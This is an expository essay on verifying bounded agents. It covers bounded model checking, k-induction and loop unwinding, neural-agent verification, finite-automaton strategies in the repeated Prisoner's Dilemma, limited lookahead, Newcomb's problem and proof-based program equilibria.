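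Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger case about the drawbacks of particular safeguards. An agent that must attach a proof to every action cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long, and one that plans only k steps ahead may miss later consequences. The objection to Melo and colleagues is also partly right. Even if a system always halts and can be checked exhaustively on any single finite configuration, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system is safe on all configurations. It can still be possible to prove that a particular system is.

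Some programmers have almost the opposite complaint about restricted languages, that they restrict too little to achieve much. In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, matklad (2024) points out that most practical problems have algorithms that take fewer than 2^(2^N) steps on inputs of size N, and that every such algorithm can be written in a language that is not Turing-complete. For N = 10 this limit already has 309 digits, so it excludes hardly anything useful. But for the same reason, matklad argues, such a language gives a programmer no practical control over running time. A program that needs a billion billion steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second, is as bad as one that never stops.

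This is a good reply to the claim that useful agents can't have provable bounds. It also means that an opponent gains little from knowing only that an agent has some bound. An agent certified to finish within a million steps can't do anything that takes longer, and whether its language is total hardly matters by comparison.

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, tries to avoid the trade-off by leaving computation unrestricted and checking only proposed actions. A program cannot send an email or pay a refund itself. Instead, it outputs a finite record of the action, its target and its details. A policy check that always finishes then allows the action, denies it or holds it for outside approval. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, reports 454 machine-checked theorems about the design, including one that no action can bypass the check. The check can prevent forbidden actions without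 analysis of the program. It doesn't help an opponent predict the program's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both moves are allowed, and the program may still run forever without proposing either.

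## What can checking every run up to a fixed length show about an agent?

In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single run shows what a certified agent will do. If the agent plays many rounds, its move in round 50 may depend on all of its opponent's earlier moves. Its owner may want to know whether any sequence of moves by the opponent leads to a bad result. With two choices in each of 50 rounds, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, sequences to try.

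Bounded model checking covers all these runs at once by turning the search into a logic problem. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, mainly to find errors in computer hardware. Model checking automatically tests whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. Earlier tools built a representation of all the states a system could reach, and often ran out of memory.

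### One formula for all runs

The method describes the system's state as a list of bits and needs three formulas about states:

- I(s) is true if the system can start in state s.
- T(s, s′) is true if the system can go from s to s′ in one step.
- P(s) is true if s is acceptable.

A run of k steps passes through k + 1 states, s₀ to s_k. Some run breaks the rule within k steps exactly when there are values for all the bits that make this formula true:

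I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(s_k))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A program called a satisfiability solver (SAT solver) then searches for such values. If it finds some, they describe a run that breaks the rule, step by step. If it proves that there are none, no run of up to k steps breaks the rule. Users usually start with k = 0 and increase it by one each time, so the first violation they find is also a shortest one.

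### Two agents in a repeated game

Suppose agent A plays tit for two tats, defecting only if its opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. Agent B always cooperates in the round after it defects, and otherwise picks its move at random. With the payoffs used so far, A falls four points further behind each time only B defects. Can A fall eight points behind within k rounds?

We write 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. A remembers B's last move, p, and the one before it, q. B remembers its own last move, b. Two more bits hold a counter e, which is 0, 1 or 2 if A is 0, 4 or at least 8 points behind. Everything starts at 0, and this is the rule T for one round:

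```
b' = 0 if b == 1, else 0 or 1    # B's move in this round
a  = p and q                     # A's move in this round
e' = e + b' - a                  # kept between 0 and 2
p' = b'
q' = p
```

A state is acceptable if e is less than 2. Five bits allow 32 states, but only seven of them can occur in a game between these two agents. The formula for k rounds has 5(k + 1) variables, plus some that the solver's standard input format requires.

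This formula is small enough to solve by hand. For k = 2, e can reach 2 only if B defects in both rounds, which T forbids, so there is no solution. For k = 3 there is exactly one:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's move | | D | C | D |
| A's move | | C | C | C |
| p, q, b, e after the round | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Points A is behind | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

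A never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates. It scores 0 in the three rounds and B scores 8.

B has only five possible sequences of moves in three rounds, so we could have tried them all. In 60 rounds it has about four trillion, while the formula has 305 variables. A solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. For example, guessing that B defects in round 1 forces B to cooperate in round 2. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction so that they don't repeat it. This method works well on many formulas from real designs, but it can still take exponential time in the worst case. The subexponential algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are faster only on impractically large formulas.

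If B made no random choices, there would be only one run, and letting the two agents play would be simpler than using the formula. The formula is useful when something is not fixed in advance, such as a random choice, a message from outside or the identity of the opponent.

### When the solver finds nothing

An owner who had stopped at k = 2 would have seen no sign that B can exploit A. The 1999 experiments had the same limitation on a larger scale. Biere and colleagues tested a circuit that shares a resource among several users and must eventually grant every request. They had no upper bound on the length of a counterexample, so they could show only that there was none of length 5 or 10. For 15 users, raising the length from 5 to 10 increased the time from 1 to 168 seconds with one solver and from 27 to 1,992 seconds with another.

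Suppose instead that A plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move, and that the opponent can be any agent. The solver finds no way to put A eight points behind in 3 rounds, or in 60. We need a further argument to conclude that there is no way in any number of rounds.

One such argument uses a *completeness threshold*, a number of steps such that if no violation occurs within them, none ever will. For a rule that every state must satisfy, the threshold can be the number of steps within which the system can reach all its reachable states. If a state consists of tit for tat's memory and the score difference, only two states are reachable. Either the players are level and A is about to cooperate, or A is four points behind and about to defect. Both can be reached within one round, so checking k = 1 proves that no opponent ever gets more than four points ahead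 of tit for tat.

The threshold is hard to find for larger systems. Confirming that d steps are enough to reach every reachable state requires showing that for every run of d + 1 steps there is a shorter run to the same state, and ordinary SAT solvers are not designed for questions of the form "for every … there is". They can instead find the longest run that never repeats a state. The length of that run is always a safe value for k, but it can be far too large. For example, if every state leads directly to every other, one step is enough to reach them all, but the longest run without repetition visits every state.

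Even the exact threshold may be too large to be practical. A circuit that counts with n bits needs only about n components, but it goes through 2^n states. *Completeness and complexity of bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues) proves that the standard method can take doubly exponential time, because k may be exponential in the number of bits and solving the resulting formula may take time exponential in its length. The threshold is sometimes much smaller for real hardware. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) reports a study in which many circuits could reach all their states within as few as 20 steps.

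### Induction over several steps

Induction can give a full guarantee without checking runs all the way up to the threshold. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck describe the method in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. The solver first checks that the first k states of every run are acceptable. It then checks that k acceptable states in a row, starting from anywhere, always lead to another acceptable state. If both checks succeed, every state of every run is acceptable.

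For tit for tat, k = 1 fails. Suppose A is four points behind but about to cooperate. This state never occurs in a real game, but the second check covers unreachable states too. The state is acceptable, but if the opponent now defects, A is eight points behind. A larger k doesn't help by itself, because the players could stay in that state by cooperating for any number of rounds before the opponent defects.

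Sheeran and colleagues solve this by considering only runs in which all states are different. The state just before the troublesome one could only be the same state, which would be a repetition, or one in which A is already eight points behind, which is not acceptable. So the proof succeeds with k = 2 and covers games of any length. Most of the hardware examples they tried also needed fairly small values of k, which surprised them somewhat.

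A small addition to the agent can make this trick impractical, though. Suppose tit for tat also contains a 40-bit counter of the rounds played. Because the counter changes every round, the players can cooperate for about 10^12 rounds without repeating a state, so k would have to be about 10^12. A checker can delete the counter if it affects nothing else, but not if the agent uses it to choose its moves.

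A better invariant can avoid the long search. One that works for tit for tat is "A is four points behind if it is about to defect, and level otherwise". This is true at the start and stays true whichever move the opponent makes, so ordinary induction with k = 1 proves it, with or without the unused counter. As with the loops in proof-carrying code, somebody has to find the invariant, but a solver can check it quickly.

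Rules about what must eventually happen need a different kind of counterexample. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play each other, but one of them starts by defecting. They then take turns defecting, and after two rounds both are back in their original states. The same two rounds will therefore repeat forever, and the pair will never reach mutual cooperation. So if a system has finitely many states and the checker sees all of them, a finite run can confirm that something will never happen, which is impossible for arbitrary programs.

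### How a running-time bound supplies k

For ordinary programs, checkers usually count passes through loops instead of individual steps. CBMC, a widely used checker for programs in the language C, replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an `if` statement. With a limit of two, for example, the loop becomes:

```
if condition:
    body
    if condition:
        body
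        assert not condition
```

The last line is an *unwinding assertion*. If the solver proves that it can never fail, two copies were enough and the check has missed no part of any run. The CPROVER manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* notes that this also establishes a worst-case execution time, measured in loop passes. According to another checker's guide, *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), if the solver finds no violation, the verdict is "true" only if the checker has fully unrolled every loop, and otherwise it is "unknown".

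*The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) uses binary search in a list of 16 numbers as an example. Each pass at least halves the remaining part of the list, so there are at most five passes, but CBMC cannot derive this bound automatically. The unwinding assertion succeeds with a limit of 6, which leaves room for the final test of the condition, but fails with any lower limit, in which case CBMC can print a run that needs more passes.

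A certified bound makes this trial and error unnecessary. Suppose an agent comes with a proof that it stops within T steps on every input of up to L bits. We can set k = T and leave the input unspecified. If the solver finds no input on which the agent defects, the agent cooperates on every such input, because no run continues past step T. We don't need a completeness threshold, induction or an unwinding assertion. The solver must still handle 2^L possible inputs. A program unrolled for T steps amounts to a circuit, so this is the circuit satisfiability problem again.

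An owner who has no proof of a bound can guess one, confirm it with CBMC's unwinding assertions, and state it in the agent's certificate. Many SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula has no solution, and a small separate program can check that proof, so the owner could run the long search once and send opponents the proof. This works only for inputs up to a fixed size. If the number of passes through a loop depends on an input of unknown size, the unwinding assertion fails at every practical limit. *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) uses induction for such loops.

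The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the kind of bound. With the bound from amortized analysis, the checker needs only 21 copies of `append` for first lists of up to 20 elements. If we know only that an agent stops within a million steps, we may need a million copies of T, and if the agent has 1,000 bits of memory, the formula has a billion variables. In 2003, Biere and colleagues gave 60 to 80 steps as the usual limit for hardware, although engineers at Compaq had found an error in a processor at step 144 after about three hours. Solvers have improved a lot since then, but a million steps of a complicated agent would still be a very large problem.

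A bound on each move also doesn't limit the number of rounds. If an agent takes at most T steps per move and the game has N rounds, its whole run takes at most N × T steps. If the game has no last round, the certificate guarantees only that each round ends, and we need induction or a completeness threshold to cover the sequence of rounds.

The checker's k is the number of rounds it checks, which is different from the agent's lookahead, the number of future moves the agent considers when it chooses. Neither tit for tat nor tit for two tats looks ahead, but we needed k = 1 to prove the first one safe and k = 3 to find the weakness of the second. An agent that looks ten moves ahead can still be exploited in round 50, and a checker with k = 10 would miss this. The agent's search takes place within a single round, so it makes T more complicated but doesn't indicate how many rounds to check.

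A successful check may also mean very little if nobody has specified what to check. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a function that computes absolute values, and it reports success because the code contains no assertions. When they turn on the check for arithmetic overflow, CBMC finds an error for the input −2,147,483,648, which has no positive counterpart among signed 32-bit integers.

Users also have to trust that the copies behave like the original loop. Researchers have often assumed this, and *Loop unrolling* (2025) formally proves it.

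### Several agents, and what they know

The state of a group of agents combines the states of all its members, so each new agent multiplies the number of possible states. Ten agents with 20 bits of memory each have 2^200, or about 10^60, joint states. The first model checkers listed states one by one and could handle a few million. In bounded model checking, these ten agents add only 200 variables per step, though the solver's running time may still grow exponentially.

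In 2003, Penczek and Lomuscio extended bounded model checking to questions about what each of several agents knows. They applied it to the problem of the attacking generals, who must agree on a joint attack although their messengers may not get through. Their framework uses *interpreted systems*, in which each agent has a local state, the part of the whole state that it can see. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state in which the agent has the same local state as it does now.

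By this definition, tit for tat knows whether it is behind, even though it keeps no score. Its local state is its opponent's last move, and in every reachable state it is four points behind if that move was a defection and level otherwise. Tit for two tats does not know how far behind B it is, because it remembers only B's last two moves. Those moves are the same after B plays D, C as after B plays D, C, D, C, but tit for two tats is four points behind in the first case and eight in the second.

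These two runs, of two and four rounds, prove that tit for two tats lacks this knowledge. A bounded check can find such pairs of runs, but it cannot by itself prove that an agent knows something, because a longer run might lead to a state that looks the same to the agent and in which the fact is false. Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek later addressed this in *Verification of multiagent systems via unbounded model checking*, which extends a SAT-based method that needs no limit k to cover knowledge. This kind of knowledge is a fact about the whole system, so an opponent that uses such results to predict an agent cannot assume that the agent acts on what it knows. Tit for tat has no code that works out the score, and knowing that it is behind does not change how it plays.

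### Agents with learned parts

A neural network's state consists of real numbers instead of a few bits, so the methods need some changes. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study agents controlled by recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They prove that questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable if linear pieces can describe both the network and its environment. Questions about unlimited runs are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every such system.

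Their fastest method tracks only the smallest and largest value that each number can take, so it ignores how the numbers depend on each other. In one of their examples, a small network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. At each step it adds y₁ − y₂ to a stored number z, where y₁ is the larger of x₂ − x₁ and 0, and y₂ is x₁ + x₂. If z falls below 0, the network resets it to 0. Since y₁ can be as large as 1 and y₂ as small as 0, the method's upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. But y₁ is never larger than y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, so z always stays at 0.

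When these ranges are too wide to settle a question, Hosseini and colleagues use an exact method. It represents each unit of the network by linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable that selects one of the unit's two linear pieces. Two layers of 32 units need up to 640 of these variables for ten steps, not counting any for the environment. The ranges from the fast method still help, because they often show that only one of a unit's two pieces is possible.

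For a simulated lunar lander controlled by a network of that size, the combined method took 396 to 553 seconds to decide whether the craft's angle would be within a given limit after ten steps. An earlier exact method took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds. An older one, which unrolled the network into a larger network without memory, needed more than two hours for five steps and did not finish six within the 10,000-second time limit.

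Tests with two and four agents used even smaller networks, with two layers of eight units per agent, and went up to nine steps. The checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A larger k is sometimes feasible for simpler systems. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) reports that it took about 30 minutes to find a counterexample at step 51 for a network controlling a pendulum, whose state is only two numbers.

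Induction did provide some guarantees for unlimited time. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. The proof took at most about 12 seconds for each angle limit they tried. A network with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, and some of its tests ran out of time. The researchers replaced the nonlinear equations of the test environments with linear pieces, so the proof covers an approximate cart and pole. Applying it to the original ones would require a limit on the approximation error.

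## What happens when an agent is known to look only a few moves ahead?

A certificate can also state how far ahead an agent looks or how much it remembers. An opponent that knows such a limit may be able to exploit it, but in some games knowing the limit gives the opponent a reason to cooperate.

Game theorists treat the two limits separately. Their usual model of limited memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for each move the opponent could have made last. Another model, *bounded recall*, lets an agent use only its record of the last m rounds. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that an automaton with one state for each possible record can play any bounded-recall strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an automaton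 has 4^m states, or 1,024 for five rounds.

### Short forecasts

In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, Jehiel (1995) studied two players who take turns. Each player forecasts a fixed number of periods ahead and chooses the action with the highest average payoff over those periods. In equilibrium, the players' forecasts are correct, including those about their own later actions. Jehiel proved that such equilibria always exist when the players have finitely many actions, that they produce cyclical play, and that giving the players more memory does not change the set of equilibria.

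*Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) illustrates the idea with a single agent that makes up to three choices. The game ends if the agent chooses Down first.

| Choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 1 |
| Up, Up, Up | 0, 2, -½ | 1½ |
| Up, Up, Down | 0, 2, -1 | 1 |
| Up, Down, Up | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Up, Down, Down | 0, 0, -1 | -1 |

An agent that sees the whole table scores 2. Suppose it sees only the current choice and the next one. At the second choice it would go Down, because from there it can see the payoff of 2 that follows. At the first choice it knows from experience that it will go Down next, but it doesn't know why. It gives equal weight to the two possible third choices, so it expects 0 + 0 + (2 − 1)/2 = ½ from going Up. It therefore goes Down and scores 1.

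An agent with a wrong forecast would do better here. If it expected to go Up twice, it would first go Up to get the 2, then change its mind at the second choice and end with a total of 2.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that considers only the current round always defects. With longer horizons, limited foresight can sometimes lead to cooperation. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) found this in a version of the game where players' assessments of later payoffs vary at random.

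An agent can gain by seeing further ahead than its opponent when a game is about to end. Suppose two agents, Near and Far, cooperate until they learn that the end is coming. Near learns this at the start of the last round and Far one round earlier. Far defects in the last two rounds and scores 3 and 0, while Near defects only in the last and scores -1 and 0. If Far had seen no further than Near, each would have scored 2 and 0. Far's extra foresight therefore gives it one more point and leaves Near with three fewer.

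Far's advantage depends on Near not knowing about it, since Near could otherwise defect earlier. In *Three steps ahead*, players choose their foresight, and each has some chance of observing the opponent's. If that chance is not too close to 0 or 1, a stable population can contain both agents that look one step ahead and agents that look three. A certificate would raise that chance close to 1, where this result no longer applies.

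### Too few states to count the rounds

If both players know how many rounds a Prisoner's Dilemma will last, the standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The argument can fail if the players are small automata. Take N = 4 and an opponent that plays tit for tat:

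| Moves against tit for tat | Score | Tit for tat's score | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| C, C, C, D | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| C, C, D, D | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| D, D, D, D | 3 | -1 | 1 |

Only the second row beats steady cooperation, and an automaton with three states cannot play it. As long as the opponent cooperates, each state always leads to the same next state. If a three-state automaton cooperates in rounds 1 to 3, its state in round 4 must be one it has already been in, so it cooperates again.

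Defecting before the last round gains one point immediately but loses three in the next round, or two if the agent saves a point by making fewer cooperative moves in total. So if both owners may use at most three states, tit for tat is a best reply to itself. The same argument works for a game of any N rounds with a limit of N − 1 states. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, introduces the subject with this case.

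Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can survive with much higher limits. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives the thresholds for a game in which mutual cooperation pays 3. If both automata have between N^(1/k) and N^k states, for some k, and N is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis sharpened this in 1994. For an average above 3 − ε in a long enough game, it is enough that one player has fewer than 2^(cN) states, where

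c = ε / (12(1 + ε)).

With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 2^(N/132). They also proved that if both players have at least 2^(N−1) states (eight when N = 4), the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

An automaton with more than N states can count the rounds. To prevent this, these equilibria have the players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that tracking it uses up the automaton's states. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this as fragile, because the pattern collapses under any noise, such as a misread move.

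The limits are also very strict by the standards of software. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so ten bits are enough to count 1,000 rounds. For two agents with 1,000 bits each, constant defection is the only equilibrium in any game of up to 1,001 rounds. With ε = 0.1, the theorem about cooperation applies to them only in games longer than about 132,000 rounds. A memory certificate that a useful agent could satisfy would therefore rarely secure cooperation in this way.

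Cooperation can also fail if owners care about size for its own sake. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studies owners who want the highest average payoff and, among automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. If both owners submit tit for tat, either can save a state by switching to CooperateBot, but the other then does better by defecting. Rubinstein proved that cooperation cannot be the outcome under these preferences.

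### Finding the best reply to an automaton

An opponent that has an automaton's code can draw it as a map. Tit for two tats has three states, depending on whether its opponent has just defected zero times, once or at least twice in a row. In an endless game, the opponent has to find the loop through these states with the highest average payoff:

| Repeated moves | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| C | 2 |
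| D, C | 2½ |
| D, D, C | 1⅔ |
| D | 0 |

The best reply to tit for two tats is to alternate between defection and cooperation, which leaves tit for two tats with an average payoff of ½. The best reply to tit for tat is to keep cooperating, so tit for tat, which has fewer states, is the safer automaton here.

In *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, Gilboa (1988) proved that finding a best reply to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and is hard otherwise. The difference arises because the number of possible combinations of the opponents' states grows exponentially with the number of opponents. One opponent with 100 states gives 100 possibilities, but ten such opponents give 100^10.

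According to *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990), finding the best reply is also hard when the player is uncertain which automaton it faces. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if the player knows in advance how many automata the opponent might be using, for example because the opponent has a fixed size limit.

A size limit alone may reveal very little about how an agent will behave. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 41 states, the sequence can be 40 moves long. An opponent that has the automaton's code can read off the combination and play it in 40 rounds, while one without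 the code may need about 2^40 rounds, roughly a trillion, to find it.

Keeping its code secret can protect a small automaton even in a game of pure conflict. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if they match and the other if they differ. Neyman reports a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that a larger automaton gains no lasting advantage unless its size grows exponentially with that of the smaller one. The smaller automaton's owner can have it repeat a random sequence of moves, making the sequence as long as the number of states allows. Publishing the limit on its size does little harm, but an opponent that reads the code learns the sequence and can win every round with an automaton of the same size.

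### A strategy that no program can answer perfectly

Some agents have a best reply that no program can play, even though every move of theirs takes a limited time. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for the endlessly repeated game in which players care only about their long-run average. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a general construction. Here is a simplified version of it for the Prisoner's Dilemma. All programs are numbered, and the opponent's move in round 2^t counts as its answer to test t:

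```
def Examiner(history):
    T = len(history) + 1
    for each test t already held:
        run program t on input t for T steps
        if it output 0 and the answer was D:
            return D
        if it output anything else and the answer was C:
            return D
    return C
```

If program t never stops, both answers pass. Examiner may take a long time to notice a wrong answer, but once it does, it defects forever.

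Some sequence of answers passes every test. An opponent that gave those answers and defected in all other rounds would average 3 in the long run, because the tests become increasingly rare. No program can do this. For any program A that plays against Examiner, some program k works out A's answer to test t, assuming that Examiner has cooperated so far. Program k outputs 0 if that answer is D and 1 if it is C, so A's answer to test k is wrong. Examiner eventually detects this mistake unless it has already caught an earlier one. Either way, A's long-run average is at most 0.

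Examiner takes little compute. In round T it makes about log₂ T test runs of at most T steps each, so it could easily be given a certified bound for each move. Fortnow and Whang proved that there is a polynomial-time strategy against which no program can even come close to the best reply.

The difficulty arises because the game never ends. If play stops after N rounds, only the mistakes that Examiner notices by then matter, and an opponent can find them by running the programs for up to N steps. This may still take far more computation than Examiner uses for its early moves. Chen and Tang found a similar gap for time-limited machines in general, where computing a best reply to a strategy is much harder than computing the strategy itself.

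Examiner also depends on being able to reward and punish. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that agents of this kind exist exactly in games where a player can earn more than its opponent can limit it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can earn 3 and its opponent can limit it to 0. In Matching Pennies, a player that can foresee its opponent's move wins whatever that move is, so it has no reason to worry about later punishment.

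### Exploiting an opponent with short lookahead

*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) makes the case against accepting a known limit. It studies games such as poker, in which players may not know everything about the position. One player is fully rational. The other looks k levels down the tree of possible moves and scores the positions there with an *evaluation function*, as a chess program might count pieces. It chooses the move with the highest expected score, assuming it plays optimally up to that depth. A few moves later, it can see further down the tree and may abandon its plan.

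The rational player commits to a strategy, and the limited player responds to it. How hard it is to find the best commitment depends on the limited player:

| Lookahead | Does the limited player lack information about the position? | How it breaks ties | Finding the best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | By a fixed rule, or against the rational player | Polynomial time |
| 1 | No | In the rational player's favour | NP-hard, even to get within a factor better than 7/8 |
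| 2 or more | No | Any | NP-hard |
| 1 or more | Yes | Any | NP-hard |

A player with full information and a lookahead of 1 chooses by the evaluation function alone, whatever the rational player plans to do, so the rational player can work out all of the limited player's choices in advance. With a lookahead of 2, the limited player also considers what the rational player will do next, so the rational player can steer it by making commitments. Kroer and Sandholm's proof turns any 3-SAT formula into such a game. At each clause, the limited player takes the path the rational player wants only if the rational player has committed to values that make the clause true.

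These are worst-case results, and small games can be easy to solve. Kroer and Sandholm computed optimal exploitation in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a tree of 55 positions, and in a four-card game with 199 positions. The first took less than 0.2 seconds, and the second usually took less than two seconds. A third poker game, with 1,935 positions, was still unsolved after two hours.

In the experiments, the limited player's evaluation function gave the value of each position under equilibrium play, which is more than such a player would normally know. In Kuhn poker, a rational player moving first could still exploit an opponent with a lookahead of 1, but an opponent with a lookahead of 2 did as well as a fully rational one. Adding random errors to the evaluations steadily increased the rational player's winnings at both depths. In the four-card game, a lookahead of 1 was much worse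 than 2 when errors were small, but the two were about equally bad when independent errors at each position were large, so looking one move further helps only if the agent can evaluate the positions it reaches.

Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that the rational player has to know its opponent's evaluation function. If it is wrong about the function, its attempt to exploit the opponent can backfire. This uncertainty gives some protection to an agent that publishes only a certificate of its lookahead, whereas publishing its code would also reveal its evaluation function.

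### When the more powerful agent does worse

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case for accepting a limit. A closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and $1,000 lies beside it. An agent may take only the box or take both. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the box if it predicted that the agent would take only the box, and otherwise left the box empty.

In the "agent simulates predictor" version, the subject of *Example decision theory problem*, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes a formulation by Gary Drescher. The predictor does not run the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power it has. The agent can run the predictor in full. The argument then goes as follows:

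1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent now treats the contents of the box as a fact that its choice cannot affect.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, taking the $1,000 as well is worth $1,000 more. The agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because the agent takes both whatever the prediction is. It leaves the box empty.
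5. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent with the same decision theory but too little computing power to run the predictor reasons that the predictor will have foreseen whatever the agent decides. It therefore takes only the box and gets the million.

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose B analyzes A's code and cooperates if it expects A to cooperate. If A can run B to the end, it learns B's move before choosing its own, and defecting then scores one point more than cooperating. B can foresee this from A's code, so both defect and score 0. If A were too small to run B, it could treat B's move as depending on A's policy, and both could score 2.

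A predictor needs little computation to correctly predict an agent that takes both boxes in every case. So the problem doesn't require a predictor that is both right and wrong, as some readers claim. It would if the agent always did the opposite of the prediction, like Contrary.

One can also dispute step 2. The predictor's output depends on a description of the agent, so the agent's way of deciding may have influenced the output even if the agent has already seen it. If the agent's choice was already fixed when it ran the predictor, we can ask what it should have chosen before then, which is the ordinary Newcomb's problem again.

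This suggests that the agent should choose a policy before it runs the predictor. It could decide to take only the box, whatever it then learns. A predictor that recognises this policy fills the box, and the agent gets the million without giving up any computing power. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a post called *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* among the responses. However, an agent that fixes its policy too early may choose badly because it has thought too little, and one that thinks for too long may learn the prediction first. The agent also has to keep to its policy when it can see that it could take another $1,000 without losing anything.

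The harm therefore comes from a decision rule that uses extra computing power to treat the opponent's move as fixed, not from the power itself. An agent that runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move also has more computing power, yet both agents can score 2.

### When a known limit helps its owner

In a zero-sum game, a binding limit cannot raise the score an agent can guarantee itself. The limit only removes strategies, and the best guarantee from the remaining strategies is never better than the best from the full set, which is why short lookahead is a liability in poker.

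The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because an opponent may defect in response to what the agent could do, even if the agent would not do it. Owners restricted to three states in a four-round game cannot cooperate three times and then defect. An agent that cannot run its predictor cannot wait for the prediction and then take advantage of it. Losing such an option helps the agent if the opponent would otherwise have protected itself against it. The opponent must learn of the limit before it moves, and a certificate makes that possible.

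The limit also has to be low enough to rule out the option in question. If running the predictor takes ten million steps, a certificate for one million proves that the agent cannot run it to the end, but a certificate for a billion does not. Even the lower limit does not rule out a shortcut, such as reading the predictor's code.

Limiting how far an agent can look ahead can remove useful abilities along with harmful ones. An agent that cannot look far enough ahead to exploit its opponent may also be unable to see that its opponent is exploiting it. If the owner can write the intended policy directly into the code, in a form the opponent can recognise, the agent can give up only the harmful option and keep its computing power.

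## How can two bounded agents predict each other without endless simulation?

The easiest code for an agent to recognise is a copy of its own. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so if both owners submit it, both score 2. If one owner submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that owner scores at most 0. The two CliqueBots therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither owner gains by submitting a different one.

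Comparing code can support many other outcomes in this way. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz's theorem covers every achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

But two owners who write the same strategy, one in C++ and the other in Python, will both score 0, because CliqueBot compares only the text. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that somebody then has to do all the reasoning in advance, outside the agent. They looked for an agent that can itself work out whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

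### Searching for a proof

DupocBot(k) is such an agent. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
def DupocBot_k(opp_source):
    if proof_search(k, "opp cooperates with DupocBot_k"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The function `proof_search` checks whether any text of up to k characters is a valid proof of the claim. There are finitely many such texts and each check ends, so DupocBot always stops. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough, but defects if k = 10, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short.

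Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two agents would do, and around 95% expected both proof searches to fail and both agents to defect.

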